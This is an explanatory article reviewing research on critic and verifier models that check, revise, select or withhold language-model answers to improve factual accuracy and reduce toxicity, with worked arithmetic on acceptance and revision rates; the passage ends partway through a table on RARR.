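# Using separate critic and verifier models to improve LLM truthfulness and reduce toxic outputs: what the evidence shows

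## What are critic and verifier models, and how can they change an answer?

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. This process doesn't check the finished answer against the facts, and a fluent answer can be false, badly argued or abusive. One remedy is to have a model read the answer before a person relies on it. The model that writes the answer is the generator. A critic is a model that describes in words what is wrong with the answer, usually so that the generator can rewrite it. A verifier is a model that gives a verdict or a score on a whole answer or a single step of it. These are roles more than kinds of software, since the same model can fill any of them when given different instructions. In several well-known systems, the critic is the generator with a different prompt.

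### Four uses of a check

In *N-CRITICS*, Mousavi, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) asked a language model (the generator) what the fashion model Eva Herzigová advertised with the slogan "Hello Boys". It answered with Herzigová's name. Two critic models then received the question and answer, and both produced objections. One objection was that the answer should have been a product, and the other named the product, Wonderbra. Given its first answer and both comments, the generator wrote "Wonderbra". This process is revision, and a system can repeat it, with new criticism after each rewrite. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) run such a loop, using web searches and a code interpreter to supply material for the criticism.

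The same question could have gone through a selection step. Generators usually pick their words partly at random, so ten tries might give "Herzigová" six times and "Wonderbra" four times. Majority voting, which needs no verifier, keeps the most common answer, which here is wrong. Best-of-N selection has a verifier score all ten answers and keeps the top one, so it can recover a correct minority answer, but only if the generator produced one. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, separates selection from correction partly because selection assumes a generator that produces correct answers reasonably often. A critic can add something new to the text, as the second critic did with the brand name.

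The system could also withhold the answer. If a verifier rejects "Herzigová", the system tells the user that it has no reliable answer, or the generator tries again. Systems often withhold toxic text too. A safety classifier, which is a model that labels prompts or answers as harmful or acceptable, blocks the message without rewriting it.

Developers can also use the verifier during training. They collect its scores on many answers and adjust the generator to make high-scoring answers more likely. This adds no computation when the model answers a question, but it can pass the verifier's errors on to the generator. Gou and colleagues observe that feedback tends to be numerical when it is used for ranking or reinforcement learning (training by reward), and written in sentences when it is used for editing.

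### What a checked answer has to beat

The simplest baseline is single-pass generation, which takes the generator's first answer unchecked and unrevised. The more demanding one is self-refinement, where the same model criticises and rewrites its own answer with no outside information. Beating single-pass generation shows that checking helped, but a system must also beat self-refinement to show that the separate critic was worth having.

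Researchers can unintentionally make either baseline too easy to beat. Kamoi and colleagues, who covered work up to May 2024, found that many reported successes started from needlessly weak first drafts. In Self-Refine, the 2023 method that popularised self-refinement, some first-draft prompts included wrongly labelled examples, while the revision prompts were sound. Several studies of toxic text credited the reviser with removing harmful content that the generator had never been told to avoid. Differences in computation also complicate the comparison. A draft, a critique and a rewrite take three model calls, which could instead produce three drafts for a majority vote.

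### Separate in what way?

A checking model can be "separate" from the generator in at least four ways. It may have different weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It may have been trained differently, for instance on thousands of labelled solutions that teach it to judge. It may have outside evidence that the generator lacked, such as a search result or the output of a program. Or it may be the same model in a fresh context, where its input leaves out the first draft or the conversation that led to it.

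Two models with different weights can still be closely related. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model checking itself, a model checking another from the same family (such as Llama 3 checking a smaller Llama 3), and cross-family verification, where the two models come from different families. *N-CRITICS* describes its critics as an ensemble of distinct models, but on the factual questions the generator was Llama-70B and the critics were Llama-70B again and WizardLM-70B, a retrained variant of Llama, so neither critic came from a different family.

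Checking a draft in a fresh context can change the answer even when the same model does the checking. A language model conditions on everything in its input, so a mistake already in the text makes the same mistake more likely later. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the model writes questions to check its own draft, then answers them in a new prompt that omits the draft. In one example, the model was asked for politicians born in New York and listed Hillary Clinton first. When asked "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" in the new prompt, it answered Chicago, and her name was removed from the list. On 56 list questions of this type, 17% of the names given by Llama 65B, a 2023 model, were correct without any check. This rose to 29% when the model could see the draft while answering the check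 questions. With the draft hidden, it was 36% when the model answered the questions together and 32% when it answered them one by one. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and it received no outside evidence.

The benefit does not carry over to every task. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that a model finds more errors in its own work when it reviews the finished text in a new session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), by the same author, revisited that study's 30 programs and documents with 150 planted errors, and dropped one run of doubtful origin. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, review in a new session scored 28.6% and review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a gap that chance could explain. The two conditions also differed in whether the reviewer saw the original request, so even a clear gap would have been hard to attribute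 to the new session.

A model can also check its own work under better conditions than it had when writing it. *VeriHarness* (2026), a system for checking long tasks, runs the generator several times and has a verifier with the same weights examine the points where the attempts disagree. The verifier has a narrower task than the generator, can look up a specific claim, and can use checks that people wrote or that came from earlier failures.

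| System | Model that checks | Outside evidence | What the checker does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gou and colleagues | The generator | Searches, program output | Nothing hidden |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues, draft-hidden versions | The generator | None | The draft, while answering check questions |
| Mousavi and colleagues, factual questions | The generator and a retrained relative | None | Nothing hidden |
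| *Cross-Context Review* | The generator | None | The conversation that produced the text |

All four count as "critic" or "review" studies, but a result from one row is little evidence about another. Swapping in a different model does not cleanly test separateness, because the new model may also be better at the job. Song acknowledges that no comparison in that experiment isolates the effect of separateness from the effect of ability.

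### The arithmetic of accepting and rejecting

Suppose that a verifier does nothing but accept or reject. Two numbers then describe its behaviour. The true acceptance rate, *t*, is the share of correct answers that it accepts. The false acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the generator is right a fraction *a* of the time, then *a·t* of all answers are both correct and accepted, and (1 − *a*)·*f* are wrong and accepted all the same. Among accepted answers, the share that is correct is

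*a·t* / (*a·t* + (1 − *a*)·*f*)

and verifier gain, a measure that Lu and colleagues introduced, is this share minus *a*.

If a generator produces 100 answers and 60 are right, a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers (*t*) and 30% of wrong ones (*f*) will accept 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Of those 66 accepted answers, 81.8% are right, a gain of 21.8 points over the generator alone. If *f* is 80% instead, the verifier accepts the same 54 right answers but 32 wrong ones, so 62.8% of the 86 accepted answers are right and the gain is only 2.8 points.

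Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *t*/*f*. The generator starts at odds of 3 to 2, which the first verifier multiplies by three and the second by 1.125. Improving a decent verifier therefore helps more if it rejects more wrong answers than if it accepts more right ones. In the first example, raising *t* to 100% lifts the result from 81.8% to 83.3%, whereas halving *f* lifts it to 90%. When *t* and *f* are equal, there is no gain, however high *t* is. This is also why a verifier's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much it helps. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is also right 90% of the time but doesn't improve the results.

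The first verifier rejected 34 answers, six of which were correct. Lu and colleagues have the generator retry rejected questions until the verifier accepts an answer, and they treat the gain as the limit of what such retrying can achieve. They assume that the generator has some chance of answering correctly, and the result depends heavily on how that chance is spread over the questions. In the extreme case, the generator always gets the same 60 questions right and the same 40 wrong. Retrying the 40 produces only wrong answers, each with a 30% chance of acceptance, until the verifier accepts one. Accuracy over the whole set then ends at 60%, where it began, even though 81.8% of the answers accepted in the first round were correct. Real generators fall between this extreme and an equal chance on every question. In Lu and colleagues' test of 144 generator–verifier pairs, the predicted gain tracked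 the actual improvement, more closely with ten tries than with three.

### The arithmetic of revision

With revision the risk is different, because a right answer can go in and a wrong one come out. The repair rate, *r*, is the share of wrong answers that become right. The damage rate, *d*, is the share of right answers that become wrong. After revision the correct answers are the ones that were right and stayed right, plus the ones that were wrong and got fixed:

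accuracy after revision = *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Suppose revision with a critic fixes a share *r* = 30% of wrong answers and spoils a share *d* = 5% of correct ones. A generator that starts at 70% accuracy keeps 66.5 points and gains 9, ending at 75.5%. With the same critic, a generator that starts at 90% keeps 85.5 points and gains 3, so its accuracy falls to 88.5%. Gains and losses cancel when (1 − *a*)*r* = *a·d*, where *a* is the starting accuracy. Solving for *a* gives *r*/(*r* + *d*), or about 86% in this example.

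Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived the same formula under other names and measured both rates for models that reconsidered their own answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, did the same for 29 models with openly available weights. The three cases below come from these papers, and all involve self-refinement by models released in 2023 or 2024. GSM8K is a set of school-level maths word problems, and BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions about a passage. The break-even points follow from the two rates.

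| Source | Generator and test | Before | *d* | *r* | Break-even | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 71.0% | 8.3% | 44.9% | 84.4% | 78.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6% | 3.2% | 23.9% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| Zhang | Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 86.5% | 88.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo damaged a smaller share of its right answers than Llama 3 8B did, but its accuracy still fell because it had so few wrong answers to repair. Damage becomes harder to offset as generators improve. At 95% accuracy, offsetting each extra percentage point in the damage rate requires 19 more points in the repair rate.

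More rounds also stop helping beyond a certain point. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that if *r* and *d* stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves toward the break-even point, *r*/(*r* + *d*), whether it starts above or below it. In the worked example, the weaker generator rises from 70% to 75.5%, 79.1% and 81.4%, while the stronger one falls from 90% to 88.5% and then 87.5%. Constant rates are a strong assumption, because the easy mistakes would probably be corrected first. But over five rounds of self-correction, the predicted accuracy for Llama 3 8B stayed close to the measured accuracy.

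When the critic is a separate model, each rate has two parts: the critic has to flag the answer, and the generator has to act on the criticism. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, ran a pilot on 100 olympiad maths problems, of which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52. A reviewer from another developer, gpt-oss-20b, flagged 27 of the 48 wrong answers, and 12 of them became right. It flagged one right answer, which survived. So *r* was 25%, *d* was zero, and accuracy rose to 64%. (Tanveer also reports a "repair rate" of 43%, but that figure divides the 12 repairs by all 28 rejections and does not belong in the formula above.)

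When the Gemini model reviewed its own work, it flagged 18 of its 52 right answers. Only three of them turned wrong, because the other 15 revisions gave the same answer as before. A damage rate of 6% can therefore hide the fact that the critic objects to a third of all correct answers. A generator that followed the critic more often would have turned more right answers wrong.

Some experiments avoid damage by revising only the answers that the researchers already know to be wrong. In this oracle setting, *d* is zero and accuracy cannot fall. The generator at 90% in the worked example would rise to 93%. A system in real use cannot do this because it would need the answer key. Gou and colleagues report both kinds of revision for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. From a starting accuracy of 84.0%, the model fell to 80.7% under ordinary revision and rose to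 91.0% in the oracle setting. If both runs fixed the same wrong answers, ordinary revision must have made about one in eight right answers wrong. Kamoi and colleagues found that some early successes of self-correction used information from the answer key, including part of the results for Reflexion, a much-cited 2023 method. They do not accept such results as evidence that models can correct themselves.

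### What counts as a better answer

Factual accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Tests with short answers mostly score it by exact match, which gives a point only if the answer is identical to the reference, or by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. "I don't know" scores zero on both. A model that declines to answer still counts as truthful, however, because it has asserted nothing false.

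Whether a check appears to help can depend on which measure is used. In the earlier example, the verifier accepted 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones. If the system declines to answer the other 34 questions, factual accuracy over all 100 questions falls from 60% to 54%, but the share of responses free of false answers rises from 60% to 88%.

A solution is logically sound if each step follows from what came before. An unsound solution can still reach the right answer, for example when two errors in a calculation cancel out. An outcome verifier may well accept such a solution, because it judges the solution as a whole and has usually been trained on whether final answers were right. A process verifier judges each step, so it at least has a chance of catching the first error.

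Toxicity covers insults, obscenity, threats and hateful language, and researchers usually measure it with another model. Mousavi and colleagues used Perspective API, an online service that scores how abusive a text is likely to seem, alongside three chatbots. In one of their examples, the generator used the word "damn" in a complaint about automated phone lines. The critics' estimates of its toxicity ranged from 25% to 57%, and the score after the rewrite was 3.5%. The new version keeps the complaint but ends by claiming that every interaction aims to make callers feel valued. The toxicity score reflects the removal of the swear word but doesn't measure whether this new claim is true.

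## Do critics make short factual answers more accurate?

Questions with short factual answers suit experiments on critics, because a program can compare each answer with a reference. Gou and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. Their method, CRITIC, has four steps:

1. The generator drafts an answer with a chain of thought, which means that it writes out its reasoning first.
2. A prompt asks what is wrong with the draft, and includes worked examples of checking whether an answer is plausible and true. The model writes search queries, and a program returns up to 400 characters from the top web page that Google finds. The limit is seven such exchanges.
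3. The model writes a criticism of the draft, based on what the searches returned.
4. The model receives the question, the draft and the criticism, and writes a new answer.

Steps 2 to 4 run at most three times, and the loop ends early if two corrections in a row leave the answer unchanged. The critic is the same model as the generator, so its only advantage is access to the search engine. The experiment therefore tests the effect of outside evidence more than the effect of a second model.

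The table gives F1 scores for ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo from early 2023) on 500 questions from each of three sets. AmbigNQ includes ambiguous questions with several accepted answers, TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and HotpotQA questions require combining facts.

| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought draft | 64.3 | 79.2 | 42.8 |
| Majority vote over ten answers | 65.4 | 81.3 | 47.0 |
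| Searching while drafting (ReAct) | 64.8 | 69.8 | 50.2 |
| Critic without search | 67.3 | 79.9 | 46.1 |
| Critic with search | 74.9 | 81.7 | 52.9 |
| Critic with search, oracle setting | 79.9 | 86.6 | 56.9 |

Most of the critic's improvement came from search. It improved on the draft by 7.7 points on average with a search engine, compared with 2.3 points when ChatGPT supplied the "evidence" from memory instead. With text-davinci-003 as the generator, the gain without search disappeared.

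ReAct searches from the start, alternating between reasoning and searching. It scored 8.2 points lower on average than CRITIC, which searches to check a finished draft. On TriviaQA, ReAct did worse than the draft written with no search at all. ChatGPT could already answer most of those questions correctly, and poor search results may have led it to wrong answers. On HotpotQA, however, ReAct came within 2.7 points of CRITIC, and running the critic on ReAct's answers barely changed the score (50.2 before, 50.0 after).

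The critic helped least on TriviaQA, where exact match rose from 72.9% to 75.1%. That gain is about the size of the standard error of one score on 500 questions, which is how much the score would typically shift with a different sample. A majority vote, with no search, reached 75.4%. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 69.5% with its chain-of-thought draft and 71.0% after the critic checked it. The same model scored 73.0% when it answered directly, without writing out any reasoning, so the critic recovered only part of the accuracy lost by drafting with chain of thought.

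### The cost of misjudging a draft

A critic with a search engine still has to identify which drafts are wrong. Gou and colleagues tested this ability separately by having ChatGPT judge its own answers. On HotpotQA, 54.0% of its verdicts were right without search and 76.5% were right with it. On TriviaQA, the figures were 83.8% and 88.2%. Accepting every TriviaQA answer would have been right 86.4% of the time, more often than ChatGPT's verdicts without search.

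In the table's oracle row, where the answer key decided which drafts to revise, the average gain was 12.4 points, compared with 7.7 without it. Mistaken verdicts therefore prevented more than a third of the possible improvement.

The researchers also used the answer key to pick the best of several fresh drafts, without criticism. On AmbigNQ this gave an exact match of 60.9%, against 69.6% for criticism in the oracle setting, so criticism helped more than repeated attempts did. On TriviaQA the fresh drafts did slightly better, at 82.0% against 80.9%. ChatGPT could evidently produce many of the missing trivia answers by trying again, but it could not reliably tell which attempt was right.

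Automatic scoring also counts some acceptable answers as errors. The researchers checked a random sample of 100 HotpotQA cases by hand. Wrong facts and misread evidence accounted for 36% of the errors in the drafts and 7% of the errors that remained after CRITIC. Another 10% of the remaining errors were correct drafts that the revision had made wrong. But 49% of the remaining errors, compared with 29% of those in the drafts, were not really errors, because the reference answer was ambiguous, wrong or out of date. Exact match therefore probably understates how much the critic helped on this set, although the people who judged the cases had also built the method.

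### A second model without search

Mousavi and colleagues instead left out the search engine and added WizardLM-70B as a critic alongside the generator, Llama-70B. After up to three rounds of criticism, exact match rose from 73.2% to 78.0% on TriviaQA, from 48.8% to 50.9% on AmbigNQ and from 41.8% to 43.1% on HotpotQA.

Each set had 400 questions, so the net gains come to about 19, 9 and 6 questions. The standard error of a single score is 2 to 2.5 points, so chance could easily explain the two smaller gains. The TriviaQA gain is harder to dismiss, but its strength as evidence depends on how many answers the critics corrected and how many they spoiled, and Mousavi and colleagues report only the totals. The gain would be strong evidence if the critics corrected 25 answers and spoiled 6, but weak evidence if they corrected 90 and spoiled 71.

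The critics' contribution is also unclear. A critic that supplies the right answer, as one did in the "Hello Boys" example, is just answering the question, and the system is combining two models' knowledge. A fair test of criticism would compare the result with WizardLM-70B's own score on the same questions. If WizardLM-70B alone reached 78% on TriviaQA, users could skip the criticism and ask it directly. The published results don't include that score, a majority vote, or a run in which Llama-70B was explicitly its own only critic. Smaller critics with 13 billion parameters did not help or made the answers worse.

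Mousavi and colleagues also claim better F1 scores than CRITIC on all three sets, but the comparison is flawed because the scores they list as ChatGPT's on AmbigNQ and HotpotQA match those Gou and colleagues published for text-davinci-003. Compared with ChatGPT's actual scores with CRITIC, Llama-70B with its critics scores higher on TriviaQA (84.7 to 81.7), about the same on HotpotQA (52.6 to 52.9) and much lower on AmbigNQ (62.5 to 74.9). Even these scores come from different generators answering different samples. On HotpotQA, Llama-70B's exact match was higher before any criticism than ChatGPT's was after it.

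### Recognising a fact without recalling it

A critic with no search engine and no better memory than the generator may still be able to correct a factual mistake, partly because a language model can often recognise a fact that it cannot produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) traced how this happens by teaching models facts invented for the experiment, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease.

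They wrote 25 such facts in each of six subjects, with ten phrasings of each, and trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences alone. During training they tested each fact in three ways, asking the model for the cure, whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and whether some wrong substance was. Every model learned to recognize answers before it could recall them, passing through a stage where it judged proposed answers well above chance but almost never produced the right one. This is plausibly because judging an answer only requires choosing between two outputs, while producing a name requires getting a whole sequence of word fragments right, so a weaker trace of the fact is enough for judging. With more training on the same sentences, recall caught up and the gap narrowed, although the smallest Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end.

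The gap between recognition and recall can reopen with further training. When the researchers trained the models on unrelated facts, recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined slowly and then levelled off. Recognition settled at a higher level in larger models and in models trained for longer on the original facts. A critic that relies on memory may therefore still catch errors about facts that the generator once learned but can no longer recall.

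Such a critic has trouble when facts change. The researchers rewrote the training sentences so that the disease had a different cure, and continued training. The models soon gave the new cure when asked for one, but when asked to judge whether a cure was correct, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The new sentences never stated that the old answer was false, and real news seldom does so either. Such a model could correctly name the current holder of an office but, as a verifier, still approve an answer that named the previous one.

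Similar patterns appear in large commercial models. On the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time (*t* = 80%) and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time (*f* = 12%). By the formula for accepted answers, if a generator is right half the time, 87% of the answers this verifier accepts would be right. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the researchers made up the wrong scores themselves, and a model is likely to accept its own mistakes more often.

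How much recognition can help depends on how often a fact appears in the training data. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could state and recognise most recent share prices, so a critic had little left to correct. Winning lottery numbers were so obscure that the models had trouble both stating and recognising them. The basketball scores fell between these two cases. On weekly music charts, both model families had more trouble rejecting a song that had held the position in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. This resembles the confusion over the two cures.

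Extra reasoning did not meaningfully improve recall or overall recognition. A model from another company does not have a fully independent memory either. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each over 90% accurate on share prices, but both got the same question wrong more than twice as often as expected by chance. Davidson and colleagues did not test search, which can supply facts that neither model remembers. They point out that the model must still judge which retrieved passages to believe.

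### Checking with search on current models

Huang and Deng (2026), in *CounterRefine*, tested a check much like CRITIC on two recent models. The baseline was harder to beat because the first draft already used web search. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one undisputed answer each. After drafting an answer, the system searches again using the question and the draft answer together. For questions about people, places, dates and numbers, it also searches for the draft answer alone. In one case, the draft said Collin Roesler won an oceanography award in 2018. The second search found a list showing that Annick Bricaud won that year, and the system changed its answer.

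The check raised the share of correct answers from 63.7% to 67.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% for GPT-5. As in CRITIC, each model checked its own drafts. Claude changed 5.6% of its answers after checking them. Of those changes, 180 helped and 8 hurt, which implies that it fixed about 11% of its wrong answers (the repair rate) and spoiled 0.3% of its right ones (the damage rate). At those rates, revision would help until the generator was right more than 97% of the time.

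The damage rate is so low because the system makes revision difficult. Under the prompt, the model must keep its draft unless the evidence strongly supports another answer. It must also quote that evidence, and an ordinary program discards the revision if the new answer shares too little wording with the quotation. As a result, nearly nine in ten wrong answers also stay wrong.

With so many questions, chance in which ones were selected cannot explain gains of 4 and 5.8 points, but each result comes from a single run. The first 100 questions alone would have overstated the gains, at 10 and 14 points. The cause of the improvement is less certain. The checked system makes two model calls and three or four searches per question, while the baseline makes one of each. On 300 HotpotQA questions, Huang and Deng compared the full method with simpler variants, including one that searched only for the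 original question and one that only had the model reconsider, with the same number of calls. The results were close together. Some form of second pass helped, but the experiment does not show that searching for the draft answer was the reason.

*CounterRefine* has no separate critic. *Critic-R* (2026) adds one that judges the search results before the generator answers. If the critic finds them inadequate, it identifies what is missing and rewrites the query. On the short-answer sets Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, every critic tested gave better results than no critic, for generators of every size tested. The largest critic, Qwen2.5-72B, usually helped most. This suggests that the critic's ability matters, but the generator might have judged the search results just as well itself, and a comparison with no critic doesn't test that.

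Search does not always find enough to settle a question. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier findings that large models tend to answer wrongly instead of declining when the supplied text is insufficient. Small models decline or make mistakes even when the text is sufficient.

### Declining to answer

When a verifier decides which answers to withhold, the result is measured by coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and accuracy on those questions. *I-CALM* (2026) treats low coverage as desirable when the withheld answers are mostly wrong, but as a failure when the system withholds answers indiscriminately and loses correct ones too.

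In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), a separate verifier questions the generator to decide whether to accept its answer. The generator supports its answer with three to five short, checkable claims. The verifier, which does not see the generator's private reasoning, then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. After a challenge, the generator defends the claim or changes its answer, and the exchange continues for up to twelve verifier turns. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the generator never changed it.

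The main test was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Generator | What decides | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers given | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Eight samples all agree | 72% | 91.5% | 35 | 12 | 8 |
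| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 24 | 24 | about 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5, must challenge once | 65% | 89.9% | 42 | 13 | about 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 71 | 2 | about 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 78 | 3 | about 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5-pro, with retries | 75% | 97.3% | 40 | 4 | about 29 |

GPT-5.4-mini reached 97.6% accuracy, but it did so by withholding nearly half of GPT-5.4's correct answers. Flash-Lite withheld 86 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, 78 of which were correct. GPT-5.5-pro matched Flash-Lite's accuracy with much higher coverage, but it had up to six attempts per question, so the gain may not all be due to a better verifier.

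For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the simpler method of answering only when eight samples agreed had higher coverage and accuracy than the stricter Haiku verifier, but used about two more calls per question. The more lenient Haiku verifier used fewer calls but let through twice as many wrong answers as the eight-sample vote. When Sonnet performed both roles in a single response, it matched the lenient verifier's accuracy (83.9%) but answered fewer questions (63%).

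The verifier does catch some errors that voting misses. The eight samples agreed on 142 questions, and 12 of those answers were wrong. The stricter Haiku verifier rejected 8 of the 12, along with 27 correct answers. Accuracy was 96.3% on the 54% of questions where the samples agreed and the verifier accepted the answer.

On harder questions, the answers a verifier accepts can be less accurate than the rest. Sonnet and Haiku were also tested on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions. Haiku accepted 31% of the answers, and 15.2% of those were right, compared with about 22% of the answers it did not accept. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess. With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 checked by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59.0% of the accepted answers were right, against 31.0% of the rest. Measuring this difference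 requires knowing which answers were right, so an operator could discover the problem only on questions with known answers, although Sedoc and colleagues describe a collapse in the difference as a warning that requires no answer key.

These tests all use multiple-choice questions, many of which depend on reasoning as well as memory. The method also does not raise overall accuracy. With Sonnet as the generator, accuracy over all the questions was 76.8% or 79.8%, depending on the version, compared with 83.3% for a majority vote. The benefit depends on what happens to the withheld questions, which a system could pass to a person or a stronger model.

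A model can also decide when to abstain. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), small models judged their own answers, and the system withheld the 20% they trusted least. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an error rate of 27.1% with this self-check, compared with 36.9% when the system ranked answers by the average probability the model gave to their wording. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the difference was smaller, 39.5% compared with 44.4%. Ranking TruthfulQA answers by the sum of the log probabilities, without a self-check, gave a lower error rate than either method, 37.5%.

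Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to do the check themselves. Each model learns to answer, generate a related question, use it to answer again, and decline if its two answers conflict. A stronger model writes the checking questions for the training examples, but users need only the trained model. On TriviaQA, Gemma-2-9B originally answered 77.0% of questions correctly and 22.0% wrongly. After one version of the training, it answered 74.3% correctly and 9.7% wrongly. Answering only when several samples agreed did almost as well, with 74.0% correct and 11.3% wrong.

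The untrained Llama 3.1 8B model gave 79.9% right answers and 14.8% wrong ones. The trained check gave 75.0% right and 10.1% wrong, and sample agreement gave 58.4% right and 2.1% wrong. Per hundred questions, sample agreement avoids 8 more wrong answers than the trained check but loses 16 to 17 more right ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

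## Can critics correct long answers and summaries claim by claim?

A short factual answer is usually right or wrong as a whole, but a biography or a summary can mix dozens of true and false statements. In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 facts in each sentence of ChatGPT's biographies, and 40% of the sentences combined supported facts with unsupported ones. A verifier that could only accept or reject the whole text would have to discard good material or let errors through. Claim-level checking judges the pieces separately, in four steps:

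1. Split the text into claims, each a short statement of one fact.
2. Find evidence for each claim.
3. Label each claim as supported or unsupported.
4. Revise the unsupported claims and leave the rest alone.

### Four claims, worked through

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a two-sentence passage written by a language model. The first sentence names Justice Ashok Kumar Mathur as head of India's seventh central pay commission. The second says the commission was created in 2014 and reported in 2016. A web search finds a page about the commission.

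| Claim | Evidence on the page | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Mathur headed the commission | Names A. K. Mathur as chair | Supported |
| It was India's seventh central pay commission | Calls it the 7th Central Pay Commission | Supported |
| It dates from 2014 | Gives February 2014 | Supported |
| It reported in 2016 | Gives November 2015 | Unsupported |

Factual precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports, here 3/4, or 75%. Scoring whole sentences would give 50%, because the second sentence contains an error. Gao and colleagues' system changed only 2016 to 2015, raising precision to 4/4. An older editing system, EFEC, replaced the passage with one sentence giving the year the commission was created. That also gives 100% precision (2/2), but the reader no longer learns who led the commission or when it reported.

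Deleting a false claim raises precision as much, or nearly as much, as correcting it. Once no false claims remain, deleting true ones doesn't lower precision. Evaluations should therefore report a second measure with precision, such as the number of correct claims left.

### How FActScore and search-based raters work

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced, measures the factual precision of biographies, using Wikipedia as the evidence. If a biography contains *n* claims and Wikipedia supports *s* of them, its precision is *s*/*n*. A model's FActScore is the average precision of the biographies it writes, so refusals don't lower the score. The score rests on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source contains no contradictions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same assumptions.

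Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that is precise but incomplete. Its facts are correct, but it never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims alongside the score.

Paying people to check a biography cost about $4, so most studies use an automatic rater. A language model splits the text into claims, a retrieval program finds Wikipedia passages, and another model judges each claim true or false. Retrieval brings the automatic score much closer to the human one. Human checkers gave biographies by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, a score of 42.5%. ChatGPT gave the same biographies 82.1% when rating from memory and 47.6% when given Wikipedia passages.

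The best raters came within two points of the human scores, but these scores are averages, so wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller Llama-based rater did, but most of its errors were wrongly accepted claims, so its overall score could be further off. A rater can therefore be accurate enough to compare two systems but still unreliable at identifying which claims need rewriting.

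Search-based raters use sources beyond Wikipedia. The rater in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama 3 70B to split each answer into claims and gathers evidence from Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph. These sources cover more claims, but web pages contradict each other more often than Wikipedia contradicts itself, so the third assumption is less likely to hold.

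Access to search does not guarantee precision either. Min and colleagues tested PerplexityAI, a product already in use in 2023 that searches the web before answering. Human checkers scored its biographies at 71.5% for factual precision. It attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so readers could infer almost nothing from a citation about whether a sentence was right.

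### Checking open-ended text against the world

Checking a summary claim by claim is a different task from checking an open-ended answer. With a summary, the checker already has the source document and only needs to decide whether it supports each claim, so a summary that faithfully repeats a false document passes. An open-ended answer has no source document, so the checker must also find evidence and decide whether to trust it.

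Gao and colleagues' system, RARR, was an early attempt at the second task. PaLM, a 2022 Google model, writes questions covering each part of the passage. Google Search returns five pages per question, and a smaller model picks the most relevant four-sentence stretch. PaLM then compares the answer implied by the passage with the one implied by the evidence. If they differ, it edits the passage, and a program discards edits that change too much. Like CRITIC, RARR searches after the draft is written.

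Human raters judged 150 passages from each of three sources on how many sentences the retrieved evidence fully supported and whether the edited passage still fully served its original purpose.

| Passages | Editor | Supported before | Supported after | Purpose fully kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's factual answers | RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% |
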